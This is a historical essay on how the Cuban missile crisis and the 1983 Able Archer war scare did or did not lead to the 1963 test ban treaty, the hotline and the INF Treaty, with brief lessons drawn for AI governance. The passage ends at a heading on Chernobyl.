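Three superpower crises occurred during the test ban negotiations, and the first two set the talks back. Anyone who argues that the missile crisis frightened the superpowers into a treaty has to explain why the Berlin crisis led them to test more.

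### A draft treaty in August 1962

The idea of banning only the tests that cause fallout came up soon after the Geneva talks began. In January 1959 John McCone, who ran the American nuclear weapons programme, suggested leaving underground tests out of a ban until both sides could agree how to monitor them. The Secretary of State told him that this was politically impossible. Three months later Eisenhower offered Khrushchev a version of the idea anyway, and Khrushchev refused. President John F. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, tried again in September 1961, two days after the Soviets resumed testing, and Khrushchev rejected their offer six days later.

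On 27 August 1962 the Americans and British presented two complete draft treaties. The first banned all tests and provided for inspections. The second banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and needed no inspectors, since instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect such tests. American officials called the second draft their "fall-back position".

A month later, Khrushchev replied that he would sign a ban covering the three environments if all the nuclear powers also suspended underground tests for five years (*Khrushchev to Kennedy*, 1962). He argued that without this suspension, people would be under "a kind of illusion" that the arms race was ending while both sides went on improving their weapons underground. He also accepted a proposal by British scientists to place two or three unstaffed automatic seismic stations on Soviet territory.

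Kennedy would not accept the five-year condition because he thought he couldn't ask the Senate to approve a treaty that would lapse if the talks on underground tests failed. But in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, sent on 8 October, he wrote that the two sides were "within striking distance" of a treaty on the other three environments, and proposed to finish it by 1 January 1963. Six days later an American plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba.

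Before the crisis, Khrushchev had only to drop his condition about underground tests to get a treaty. This is some evidence that there might have been one without the crisis. But his friendly letters are not very reliable evidence, because he was secretly shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba. The same September letter accused the United States of threatening the island, and Khrushchev had good reason to keep Kennedy calm for a few more weeks. The disagreement over underground tests was also nearly a year old. The Soviets had proposed much the same bargain in November 1961, and the West had rejected it.

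People had proposed a direct line before the crisis too. Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American magazine *Parade*, campaigned for one in 1960, and the disarmament plan the United States published in April 1962 included rapid communication between heads of government.

### The crisis and the hotline

Kennedy learned of the missiles on 16 October. For six days he and his advisers secretly discussed whether to bomb the sites or invade Cuba, then on 22 October he announced a naval blockade. On 27 October Soviet forces shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. The next day Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

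Kennedy and Khrushchev brought up arms control while they were still ending the crisis. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* prints their messages of 28 October, in which Khrushchev said he wanted to keep discussing a ban on nuclear weapons. Kennedy answered, "Perhaps now, as we step back from danger, we can together make real progress". He named a test ban and the spread of nuclear weapons as the priorities.

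The hotline is the clearest result of the crisis. The leaders' messages had taken hours to encode, send and translate, so Khrushchev had his last one read out on Moscow radio to save time. The hotline, a teletype link, fixed a problem that both governments had just experienced. It was cheap and didn't require either side to give up weapons or admit inspectors. Even so, they didn't sign the agreement until 20 June 1963, nearly eight months after the crisis.

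The test ban did less well at first. Negotiators had planned to resume in November, but the crisis took up everyone's attention, and Kennedy's target of 1 January passed without a treaty. The crisis may have delayed the treaty before it helped it.

### Three inspections or seven

On 19 December Khrushchev wrote that he would accept two or three inspections a year, the largest Soviet concession in the weeks after the crisis. This was a return to his own earlier position, since the Soviets had offered three a year in July 1960. The concession looks like a result of fear only when compared with the previous year or so, when the Soviets had refused all inspections.

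Khrushchev thought the Americans had already offered the number of inspections he proposed, but Kennedy told him they had never made such an offer. Soviet diplomats had reported that Arthur Dean, an American negotiator, mentioned two to four inspections in private conversations. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, and that only two of them had to be in regions where earthquakes are rare. No American record of the conversations exists. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the State Department's digest of its arms control papers, repeats Dean's claim that no interpreter was present, while Burr and Montford name an interpreter who backed Dean's account.

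Talks in New York in January 1963 ended without agreement. The Americans asked for eight to ten inspections, although Kennedy had privately authorised his negotiator to settle for five. The Soviets would not accept more than three. By April the Americans had lowered their request to seven.

The original American figure of twenty inspections a year was based on checking one in five of the roughly one hundred unidentified tremors in the Soviet Union each year. Suppose, for illustration, that a government hid five tests among those hundred tremors and inspectors chose sites at random. Twenty inspections would have about a two in three chance of finding at least one test, seven about 30 percent, and three about 14 percent. If there were only fifty unidentified tremors, also a hypothetical figure, seven inspections would have a better than even chance. It therefore mattered that VELA, an American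 research programme, reported in 1962 that the Soviet Union had fewer small earthquakes than the Americans had thought. Inspectors guided by intelligence reports would also do better than random selection.

By this reckoning, a compromise at five inspections should have been possible. Burr and Montford doubt that this would have been enough, because the two sides had not agreed how the inspections would work, and the Soviets refused to discuss that until the number was settled. Suspicion had also grown. The KGB had recently caught Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who had given the West important information about the Soviet arsenal. In March 1963 Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one" to his three inspections, and that Western scientists who favoured inspection were helping to bring in spies.

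On 15 April 1963, Kennedy and Macmillan wrote to Khrushchev that they had "reached an impasse" and offered to send senior envoys to Moscow (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*). That month, according to a press report, Khrushchev hinted that he might withdraw even the offer of two or three inspections (Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*). American officials saw little hope for a comprehensive test ban and carried on because they had no better idea.

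Someone studying the missile crisis in April 1963 would have concluded that it had opened a window for arms control that had since closed. Despite the goodwill of the autumn, the United States and the Soviet Union were still arguing six months later over how many on-site inspections a test ban should allow each year, and they had signed no agreement.

### From the impasse to a treaty

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy announced that the United States would conduct no more atmospheric tests as long as others refrained, and that envoys would go to Moscow. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who had met Khrushchev secretly several times to try to get past the dispute over inspections, contributed to the speech. Kennedy also said that nuclear powers must never force an opponent to choose between "a humiliating retreat or a nuclear war", plainly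 a reference to Cuba. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt.

On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. He no longer required anyone to suspend underground tests. That concession had been missing since the previous autumn, and until late spring he had rejected such a treaty outright.

The Moscow talks opened on 15 July. The American envoy was Averell Harriman, a former ambassador to Moscow. He reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev withdrew the offer of two or three inspections at the start of the first meeting and said he would not accept even one. When Harriman assured him that the United States had no intention of spying, Khrushchev compared this to a cat promising to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. But he was ready to sign a ban that needed no inspectors,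 and Harriman handed him a copy of the Western draft of August 1962.

The final treaty was that draft with two main changes. The Soviets objected to a clause permitting nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, and to another letting a country withdraw from the treaty. On 17 July the Americans gave up the clause on peaceful explosions in exchange for a withdrawal clause. The negotiators initialled the text on 25 July, and their governments signed it on 5 August, 21 days after the talks had opened.

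Advocates of ready-made policy can fairly count this as a success. The draft itself may not have saved much time, because the treaty was short and Khrushchev had brought his own draft. The more valuable preparation was the four years American officials had spent arguing about what they could detect and what the military would tolerate, which allowed Kennedy to send Harriman with authority to conclude a limited treaty on the spot. If they had begun that argument in October 1962, they would probably not have finished by July. For AI treaties, this suggests that getting officials to work through the trade-offs beforehand may matter more than having a polished text.

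### Other reasons for a treaty in 1963

Several other developments could account for the treaty. They differ in what they predict about when it should have come.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fright over Cuba | Concessions soon after October 1962, and fewer later | Khrushchev offered inspections within two months, but took eight to make the concession that mattered |
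| The Soviet quarrel with China | Soviet concessions as relations with China broke down | The concession came as Soviet-Chinese talks were about to begin in Moscow |
| Completed test series | No treaty until both sides had finished testing | Both finished by the end of 1962 |
| Fear that nuclear weapons would spread | Steady interest for years, rising as China neared its first test | Both sides raised the subject throughout |
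| A partial ban needed no inspectors | A partial ban once both sides gave up on inspections | They gave up in July 1963 and signed in August |

China is the strongest alternative to the crisis as an explanation for when the treaty was agreed. Mao Zedong's government was developing a bomb and regarded the test ban as a move against China. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted the treaty to isolate China as a country that refused to cooperate. A Chinese delegation led by Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow during Harriman's visit, attacking Soviet policy. The Soviet foreign minister's wife told the American ambassador at a reception that the treaty would let Moscow call Beijing to account when China tested a bomb.

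It is unclear whether the quarrel with China led Khrushchev to seek a treaty or his negotiations with the Americans made the quarrel worse. He made his offer before the talks with the Chinese had failed, and the Chinese were angrier because he was negotiating with the Americans. When Harriman asked him about China, Khrushchev would not discuss it and suggested that Harriman go to Peking, if he could get a visa. Most of the evidence about Khrushchev's motives comes from Americans who were guessing at them. The CIA's list of motives, made after the treaty, included West Germany, China and a wish to cut defence spending.

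A treaty was unlikely in the autumn of 1962, whatever Kennedy thought about "striking distance", because both countries were still testing. The Americans tested in the Pacific until 3 November, and the Soviets continued their own tests until December. In July 1963 Khrushchev told Harriman that there had been enough tests and that both sides could go on building weapons without more. But he had also said there had been enough in September 1962, while his own tests were continuing, so the dates of the tests are better evidence than his statements. By the summer of 1963, each government was giving up testing that it had finished with for the moment. This was not true in 1960, when American weapons laboratories were impatient to start again.

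Fear of proliferation can explain why Kennedy and Khrushchev cared about a test ban but not why they agreed on one in the summer of 1963. That March, Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Khrushchev worried most about West Germany, particularly since Washington was proposing a nuclear fleet that its European allies would share. These fears had existed since the 1950s, although China's approaching nuclear test made them more urgent.

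The absence of inspectors mostly explains the treaty's form, but it doesn't by itself explain the date, because the West had been offering similar terms since 1959. By the spring of 1963, talks on a comprehensive ban had failed after a winter of argument over the number of inspections, and both governments knew that a limited ban was the only treaty they could get.

Historians generally treat the crisis as one of several causes. The Office of the Historian says that the crisis "sounded an alarm" to both leaders. Burr and Montford agree that it made both sides more interested in a test ban, but they credit the secret correspondence and the American University speech with ending the impasse. Marc Trachtenberg's *A Constructed Peace* treats the test ban treaty as part of a larger settlement over Germany, in which West Germany would go without nuclear weapons and the Soviets would stop threatening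 West Berlin. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the movement against nuclear weapons, gives more credit to public protest.

Ben Norman's review of past disasters in The Option Space gives the crisis a larger role, suggesting that it led to the hotline and the test ban, which in turn laid the groundwork for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the first agreement limiting strategic missiles in 1972. The later treaties did build on the 1963 agreements. But the American Secretary of State was already discussing limits on the spread of nuclear weapons with the Soviet ambassador in August 1962, so the crisis did not start that effort either.

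The most plausible account is that the crisis changed the two leaders more than their negotiating positions. Each had seen the other back away from war, which gave them reason to write privately, to believe a conciliatory speech, and to keep trying after the talks failed in the winter. The crisis could not produce agreement on inspections, because neither side's interests there had changed. A partial treaty might well have come in 1963 or 1964 without it. If a similar crisis had happened in 1959, before the West had settled on a limited ban and while the weapons laboratories were pressing for more tests, it would probably have produced a hotline at most.

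### The price of Senate approval

Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate, and he could not have got it if the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had testified against him. In April 1963 they had still been arguing that only vigorous testing in every environment could keep the United States ahead. In August they agreed to support the treaty if the government accepted four safeguards:

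- an "aggressive" programme of underground tests
- continued funding for the weapons laboratories
- readiness to resume atmospheric tests if national security required it
- better means of detecting other countries' tests.

Carl Kaysen, an adviser to Kennedy who was in Moscow for the talks, later called this a "high price". The third safeguard alone kept ships, aircraft and laboratories on standby until 1993, which cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion. Underground tests became routine, and the laboratories that the treaty was supposed to restrain had a stronger claim to public money than before.

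The treaty was popular on these terms. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it came into force on 10 October. A comprehensive ban would have been much harder to get through the Senate. In the spring, the Americans were asking for more than twice as many inspections as Khrushchev would allow, and senators from both parties were already attacking the inspection proposals as too weak. Even if Khrushchev had agreed to five inspections, Kennedy would have had to persuade the Senate that five were enough.

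### What the treaty changed

The treaty's greatest success was in public health. The three signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere after hundreds of such tests. A government study completed in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, but on a smaller scale. France held 50 tests from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s, and China held 23 between 1964 and 1980. The superpowers had conducted nearly three times that combined total in two years.

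The treaty allows underground tests only if no radioactive debris leaves the country, according to the summary in *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. But National Security Archive (2013) published documents showing that both superpowers' underground tests sometimes released radioactive gas and particles that crossed borders. Neither government wanted a public argument about violations, so both largely kept quiet.

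The treaty did very little to limit the arms race. The American government began preparing a series of larger underground tests in the month the treaty was signed. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, had told Kennedy in 1962 that an atmospheric ban would let the United States keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. He tried to win over the West German chancellor by saying that the treaty would leave America with nuclear technology "which the Soviets will never be able to obtain". Khrushchev told Harriman that the treaty would satisfy the public that nobody was contaminating the air, but would not stop the arms race.

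The test ban treaty's effect on proliferation is harder to judge. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom the Atomic Heritage Foundation quotes, thinks the treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. That is reasonable for countries with small budgets. But the treaty did not stop China, the country that had worried Kennedy most, from testing its first bomb in October 1964.

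The Soviet Union also concluded from the Cuban crisis that it needed more missiles. It had backed down when the United States had several times as many missiles that could reach the other's territory. Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, reportedly warned an American negotiator soon afterwards that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviets again. The Soviets had a few dozen intercontinental missiles in October 1962 and more than a thousand by the end of the decade. Some of the new missiles were in development before the crisis, so it can't have caused the whole build-up. But it gave Soviet leaders a strong argument for funding the build-up, much as Sputnik had done for American politicians.

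### When the window closed

The window for a comprehensive test ban closed on the first day of the Moscow talks, when Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. Soviet leaders kept refusing foreign inspectors for more than twenty years, until around the time of Chernobyl.

The partial treaty removed much of the pressure for a complete one. Ordinary people had campaigned against testing because fallout had put strontium in milk and poisoned fishermen, and once the tests went underground there was less to photograph or fear. Khrushchev had predicted something close to this in September 1962, when he objected that a partial ban would leave people thinking the problem was solved. Officials still wanted a full ban. According to documents from the National Security Archive, two of President Jimmy Carter's senior advisers told him in 1978 that it was central to preventing the spread of nuclear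 weapons. The Arms Control Association notes that underground testing continued for three decades and that countries did not complete a comprehensive treaty until 1996. That treaty has never entered into force.

This suggests that advocates should notice which part of a problem worries the public. If a compromise fixes that part first, they may have to pursue the rest without much public support. It doesn't show that Kennedy should have held out for a comprehensive ban. None was available in July 1963, and if he had insisted on one, the superpowers might have resumed testing in the atmosphere.

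The window for smaller agreements stayed open somewhat longer. After the negotiators had finished the text, Khrushchev wrote that he wanted to go on "building upon our initial success" (the letter appears in HistoryCentral's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*). At the Moscow talks he had suggested a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, a freeze on military budgets, and observers at railway junctions and airfields to guard against surprise attack. The pact would have raised the question of whether the West recognised East Germany, so Harriman had promised only to consult America's allies. By the end of 1963 the two governments had outlined an agreement to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, which became part of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

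Historians still disagree about whether Kennedy and Khrushchev could have done more, and Mastny (2008) asks in the subtitle of *The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty* whether the treaty was "a missed opportunity for Détente". Kennedy was assassinated in November 1963, and the Communist Party removed Khrushchev in October 1964, two days before the Chinese nuclear test. Khrushchev's successors immediately called for an end to all nuclear testing (N.Z. Press Association, *Russian Call To End Nuclear Tests*), but they also renewed the demand that Western forces leave Berlin.

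## Did the 1983 war scare change nuclear policy?

Historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack during a NATO exercise in November 1983, and about whether the scare had anything to do with the INF Treaty four years later. The most frightening events of that autumn mostly took place in secret. The public had been able to follow the Cuban missile crisis almost as it happened because President Kennedy announced the blockade on television.

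### A tense autumn

In 1979 NATO decided to base new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and the first were due at the end of 1983. Some were Pershing IIs, which were fast ballistic missiles, and the rest were ground-launched cruise missiles. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on missile defence. Soviet officials could now imagine the United States destroying most of their missiles in a first strike and using the defences developed under SDI to stop the rest.

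On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace on its way to Seoul. All 269 people on board died. Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, privately told the head of the East German secret police that the Soviets had taken the airliner for a spy plane.

On 26 September, Soviet early-warning satellites signalled that American missiles were approaching. The system gave at most 25 minutes' notice of an attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided at once that it was a false alarm, and the General Staff in Moscow accepted his judgement.

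The NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, followed in November. It was a command post exercise, in which headquarters staff practised the decisions and messages that would lead to the use of nuclear weapons. In the script, Soviet forces had already invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, and then attacked West Germany with chemical weapons. The scripted NATO forces fired nuclear weapons at cities in Eastern Europe and, when this failed to stop the invasion, launched an all-out attack. American officials knew that the Soviets were nervous, so they kept Reagan and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise to make clear that it was only a rehearsal.

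The first new missiles reached Western Europe later that month. Soviet negotiators in Geneva responded by walking out of the talks on limiting them.

### The evidence for a near miss

Soviet air forces in East Germany went on alert on the evening of 2 November. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, described the alert in *End of Tour Report Addendum* (1989), a memo he wrote before retiring. Each fighter-bomber regiment had orders to arm one squadron and have it ready to take off within 30 minutes. If the order applied everywhere, it covered at least 108 aircraft. One squadron asked to leave off a piece of jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight and balance problem. Perroots's analysts inferred that the squadron was carrying weapons it had never loaded before.

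Perroots's commander asked him whether American forces should raise their own readiness. Perroots advised him to wait, because there was not enough evidence to justify it. A month later Perroots received a report that a second Soviet air force had also gone on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He wrote in 1989 that he wasn't sure what he would have advised had he known this then.

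The memo prompted an investigation by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. Its report of February 1990 stayed secret until 2015, when the National Security Archive, a research group that campaigns for the release of government records, obtained it. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes the Board's findings, which drew on hundreds of documents and interviews with more than 75 American and British officials. Soviet units had moved nuclear weapons out of storage by helicopter. They had also flown more than 36 intelligence missions and stopped all other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft free for combat. The Board had "little doubt" that the exercise genuinely worried the Soviets, and concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations on a "hair trigger".

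The exercise also differed from those of earlier years. NATO had changed the format of its nuclear messages, and before the exercise began it rehearsed raising the alert level step by step. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. In the manoeuvres leading up to Able Archer, 19,000 American soldiers had flown to Europe on 170 flights under radio silence.

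The Board thought RYaN had primed the Soviets to misread all this. RYaN was a project in which the KGB and its allies looked for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, such as unusually full car parks at government buildings and large blood drives. Much of what the West knew about RYaN's tasks came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. Gordievsky said that on 8 or 9 November he saw an urgent telegram about an alert at American bases, and concluded from it that Moscow thought the countdown to war might have begun.

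### The evidence against

Simon Miles, a historian at Duke University, objects in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that most of this evidence shows what Western officials believed the Soviets were thinking. All but one of the documents in Nate Jones's 2016 book on Able Archer, for example, are Western. Miles instead used the archives of Moscow's allies. East German officers knew the script in advance and reported that its nuclear part reflected the purpose of the exercise, not NATO's view of the world situation. Czechoslovak military intelligence wrote little more than a page about the exercise. An East German spy at NATO in Brussels saw no sign of preparations for war.

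Miles also looks for a reaction among Soviet leaders and finds none. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, met on 15 November and discussed only domestic business. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, later said that the Politburo never discussed the exercise. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was too ill to attend, but his security staff remembered no emergency visits to his bedside. By contrast, the Politburo had held an emergency meeting the day after the Korean airliner was lost.

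According to Miles, RYaN was still a research project run by scientists. A month before the exercise, Kryuchkov told the East Germans that the "central and fundamental decisions" about it had yet to be made, and officials did not settle the list of 292 warning signs until 1986. Miles accepts that some Soviet units went on alert, but he thinks they were showing NATO that they were ready. He points out that the alert ended on 9 November, just when the script reached the use of nuclear weapons. Anyone who expected a real attack under cover of the exercise would have stayed on guard.

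He makes a similar argument about the false alarm in September, that Soviet commanders would not have accepted Petrov's verdict so quickly if they had been expecting an attack. This argument is less convincing, because the satellite system was only a year old and officers could distrust it while still fearing an American attack.

### Weighing the two cases

Miles's evidence about the political leadership is good, but the KGB's archives are closed and much other Soviet material is still inaccessible. Moscow's allies may not have known everything that worried Soviet generals. Many of the officers he quotes spoke years later, and a retired general has some reason not to admit that a routine exercise frightened him.

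Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, is less convincing about Perroots. He claims that Perroots changed his mind years later because of Gordievsky's story, not because of new information about what Soviet forces had done. Perroots's memo contradicts this. Perroots learned of the second alert in December 1983 and spent the next six months raising it with everyone cleared to hear about it. He did not have access to Gordievsky's reports until 1985, and he stressed twice that Gordievsky had known nothing of the military alert. The evidence for the alert is therefore separate from Gordievsky's story, and doubts about Gordievsky do not weaken the evidence that aircraft were armed.

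The alert's timing is harder to interpret than Miles suggests. A British intelligence report dated the exercise to 2–11 November, and Perroots remembered it starting on 3 November. Miles says it began on 7 November, and Jones rejects the British dates in a letter to a journal, Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017). If Miles is right, the Soviet aircraft went on alert five days before the exercise began, which looks more like a planned precaution than a panic. But the Board found that flights remained suspended until 10 November, so the Soviets may not have relaxed just as the nuclear phase began.

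American intelligence officials disagreed about whether Soviet leaders feared war. A May 1984 estimate concluded that they saw no real danger of imminent war, a judgement the Board later called overconfident. In the CIA's *Comments on Memorandum of Lieutenant General Perroots*, two officials called the alert "worrisome" but noted that no other Soviet strategic forces had joined it. They also suggested that Andropov, while head of the KGB, may have exaggerated the threat to win the army's support in his bid for power. Some analysts thought the Soviets wanted Washington to notice their precautions and become more conciliatory.

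The dispute has continued partly because governments keep changing what historians may read. The State Department printed Perroots's memo in an official history in February 2021. In 2025 it removed 15 pages on Able Archer from that history without announcing it, after an appeals court had upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original memo. The National Security Archive (2025) republished the pages that November with other records, including a February 1984 article for Soviet officers. In it, Colonel L. V. Levadov wrote that NATO's 1983 exercises had been hard to distinguish from preparations for a large-scale attack. Miles had found this kind of Soviet evidence lacking, and Levadov was writing within months of the exercises. But he was discussing a whole year of exercises, and he opened by quoting the defence minister's view, which a colonel was unlikely to contradict in print.

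Soviet air commanders probably took real precautions, some of them involving nuclear weapons, while the political leaders worried about American intentions in general but did not expect an attack that week. A war would have required further mistakes. According to Gordievsky, analysts in Moscow expected a real attack to come when NATO was at an alert level called State Orange. NATO was simulating State Orange when Perroots's commander asked about raising the real alert level. Soviet commanders might have taken a real increase as confirmation that an attack was coming. Perroots admitted that he did not know how close to war they had come, "or even if that was a possibility at all".

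### The Reagan reversal

In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), the political scientist Beth Fischer argues that Reagan changed his Soviet policy in the winter of 1983–84. According to the Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan*, she compares two speeches. On 31 October 1983, Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, described the Soviet Union as the greatest threat to US and world security. In a televised speech on 16 January 1984, Reagan stressed what the two countries had in common and said he wanted "genuine cooperation" and regular meetings between senior officials.

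Reagan's diary and memoirs offer some support for the idea that fear moved him. On 18 November, a week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the Americans should tell them nobody intended to attack. In his memoirs, he recalled beginning to realise that many Soviet officials feared an American first strike. He had already seen *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear weapons destroy a town in Kansas, and it had left him "greatly depressed".

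The order of events makes it difficult to give Able Archer much of the credit.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 1982 | A Cabinet-level group discusses where to go next with the Soviet Union |
| 17 January 1983 | Reagan signs a directive that puts arms control on the agenda with Moscow |
| June 1983 | George Shultz, the secretary of state, secures regular weekly meetings with Reagan |
| 10 October 1983 | Reagan writes in his diary about *The Day After* |
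| 11 November 1983 | Able Archer 83 ends |
| 19 November 1983 | Shultz's group on Soviet policy discusses a speech |
| Mid-December 1983 | A draft of the speech is ready |
| 16 January 1984 | Reagan gives the speech |
| 19 June 1984 | The head of the CIA sends Reagan a memo on Soviet war preparations |

The January 1983 directive came ten months before the exercise. The State Department's *Preface* to its documents on these years treats it as the basis for later policy, with four subjects for discussion: arms control, human rights, regional conflicts and relations between the two countries. Defence officials thought negotiating was futile, and Shultz spent much of 1983 trying to get round them. In a note from late 1982, printed by the Office of the Historian, Dam records that the Cabinet-level group had put him in charge of working out the details. He had therefore been helping to plan the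 new policy for a year when he gave the speech that Fischer uses as an example of the old one.

Minutes in the Reagan Library show that the group that met on 19 November already had two policy papers to discuss. Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on Reagan's staff, began drafting the speech that month. In a memo on the draft, also in the Reagan Library, he advised against announcing new initiatives because the Soviets would dismiss a proposal they first heard in public. The speech therefore changed the tone of American policy more than the substance. On the evening he gave it, Reagan wrote that it was meant to counter Soviet propaganda that he was insincere about peace, while leaving the door open.

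Reagan also probably did not know about the Soviet alert when he spoke. The Board found that his daily intelligence briefings during Able Archer did not mention the alert or the exercise. The CIA memo of June 1984, with its "rather stunning array of indicators", led him to call the events "really scary" five months after the speech.

Reagan had heard something of Gordievsky's reports earlier. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said in 1988 that he had discussed them with Reagan throughout 1983, but that Reagan suspected the Soviets were either irrational or pretending to be afraid. Reagan's diary entry of 18 November sounds much more sympathetic, and it is better evidence because he wrote it at the time. But the entry doesn't mention the exercise. The airliner, the film and months of angry Soviet statements could all have prompted it.

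Reagan also hated nuclear weapons, which gave him a reason to negotiate that was independent of the war scare. He told the Japanese parliament in November 1983 that he dreamed of seeing them disappear, and War on the Rocks quotes minutes from December 1984 in which his goal was still their "total elimination". Shultz and Matlock had prepared the turn to negotiation before the exercise, so the policy did not originate in fear, though fear may have made Reagan more willing to adopt it and gentler in how he spoke to the Soviets.

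The speech had little immediate effect in Moscow. The Soviet authorities told their media to treat it as nothing new, and the official news agency called it propaganda.

### From the zero option to the INF Treaty

The proposal that eventually settled the dispute over missiles in Europe came two years before the war scare. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the new American missiles if the Soviets scrapped all their land-based intermediate-range missiles, an offer that became known as the zero option. The Soviets refused because they would have had to give up deployed missiles, while the United States would only have cancelled a planned deployment.

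Many people at the time suspected, understandably, that Reagan's officials had chosen the zero option because they expected the Soviets to refuse it. Lawrence Wittner notes in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that by that month 32 members of the Committee on the Present Danger, including Reagan, had joined the administration. The committee had led the opposition to President Carter's arms control efforts.

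After the Soviet walkout in November 1983, American officials spent all of 1984 looking for a way to restart talks. The main obstacle was SDI, which the Soviets wanted to restrict. In January 1985 Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed on new negotiations covering long-range missiles, intermediate-range missiles and defences together. Andropov had died in February 1984. His successor, Konstantin Chernenko, died in March 1985, just before the new talks began, and Gorbachev replaced him.

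At first, Gorbachev would not finalize a missile agreement unless the Americans accepted limits on SDI. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Reagan came close to agreeing on enormous cuts, but the talks failed over SDI. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped the condition for missiles in Europe, and he and Reagan signed the INF Treaty that December. It eliminated all the two countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, nearly 2,700 in total, and let each side inspect the other's sites.

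The zero option was a ready-made policy because governments could adopt it six years later, even if some of its backers had never wanted that. But it needed a Soviet leader willing to accept it. It may also have needed the American missiles to be in place, because the Soviets then had something to gain by giving up their own. Wittner emphasizes public protest more and argues that American officials responded to critics of the arms race. All three explanations can be partly true, and none requires a war scare in November 1983.

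### Does a four-year gap fit?

The war scare does not work as an example of a crisis window. In the months after it, when alarm should have been strongest, the missiles arrived on schedule and the talks collapsed. The two sides took another fourteen months just to agree to hold new talks. Gorbachev and Reagan could plausibly have signed the treaty even if Able Archer had never taken place, but the treaty seems much less likely if Gorbachev had not come to power.

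The scare could still have affected policy more slowly. Reagan had wondered whether the Soviets really feared the United States or were only pretending to. If the reports of 1983 and 1984 persuaded him that some of the fear was real, he would have been more willing to trust Gorbachev later. He was interested enough to meet Gordievsky in 1987, the year of the treaty. Such a lasting change in one man's beliefs would be closer to a "risk awareness moment" than to a crisis window. The change is plausible, but historians have no good way to separate its effects from those of Reagan's older dislike of nuclear weapons.

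The shooting down of the Korean airliner fits the idea of a crisis window better. On 24 November 1983, less than three months later, the Politburo decided that Soviet forces would not again shoot down a stray foreign aircraft in the same way. In May 1984 governments agreed to amend the main treaty on civil aviation to explicitly forbid using weapons against civilian aircraft in flight. People around the world had known about the shooting within days, and the remedy was narrow enough that few governments had much reason to oppose it.

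### A warning that few people heard

In 1988 the public first heard that Able Archer had alarmed the Soviets, when the journalist Gordon Brook-Shepherd published *The Storm Birds*, a book on Soviet defectors. By then Reagan and Gorbachev had signed the INF Treaty. The people who marched against the missiles in 1983 were afraid of nuclear war, but they did not know about Petrov's false alarm or the armed aircraft in East Germany. Campaigners and legislators could not act on events they had not heard of, so any effect on policy had to come through the few leaders and officials who knew.

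What those leaders heard depended on their advisers. When the British ambassador raised the danger with the State Department, its intelligence bureau prepared a sceptical account to discourage him, as Jones and colleagues describe. Some American officials suspected the British of using the scare to get Reagan to soften his language and delay the missiles. The State Department later asked for a version of the May 1984 estimate to share with NATO allies. The version the allies received left out Able Archer, although their own forces had taken part in the exercise.

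A secret warning does have the advantage that it has to persuade only a handful of people, who can act on it without a public quarrel. In 1984 this led to some small, sensible improvements to the alert system, though none of them limited nuclear weapons. Perroots arranged for his analysts to get the most sensitive reports faster, and he suggested moving the exercise away from the Soviet national holiday on 7 November. A heavily censored memo from that March suggests that some American officials also considered warning Moscow before future nuclear exercises.

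An AI company that discovers a near miss in its own systems could produce the same kind of warning. Its executives and a few officials might take it seriously, but outsiders could neither check their account nor press them to act, and anyone who raised the alarm could face suspicion, as the British did. A full investigation of Able Archer began only because a general about to retire wrote a memo more than five years after the exercise, and the public could not read the findings for another quarter of a century.

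## What did Chernobyl change?

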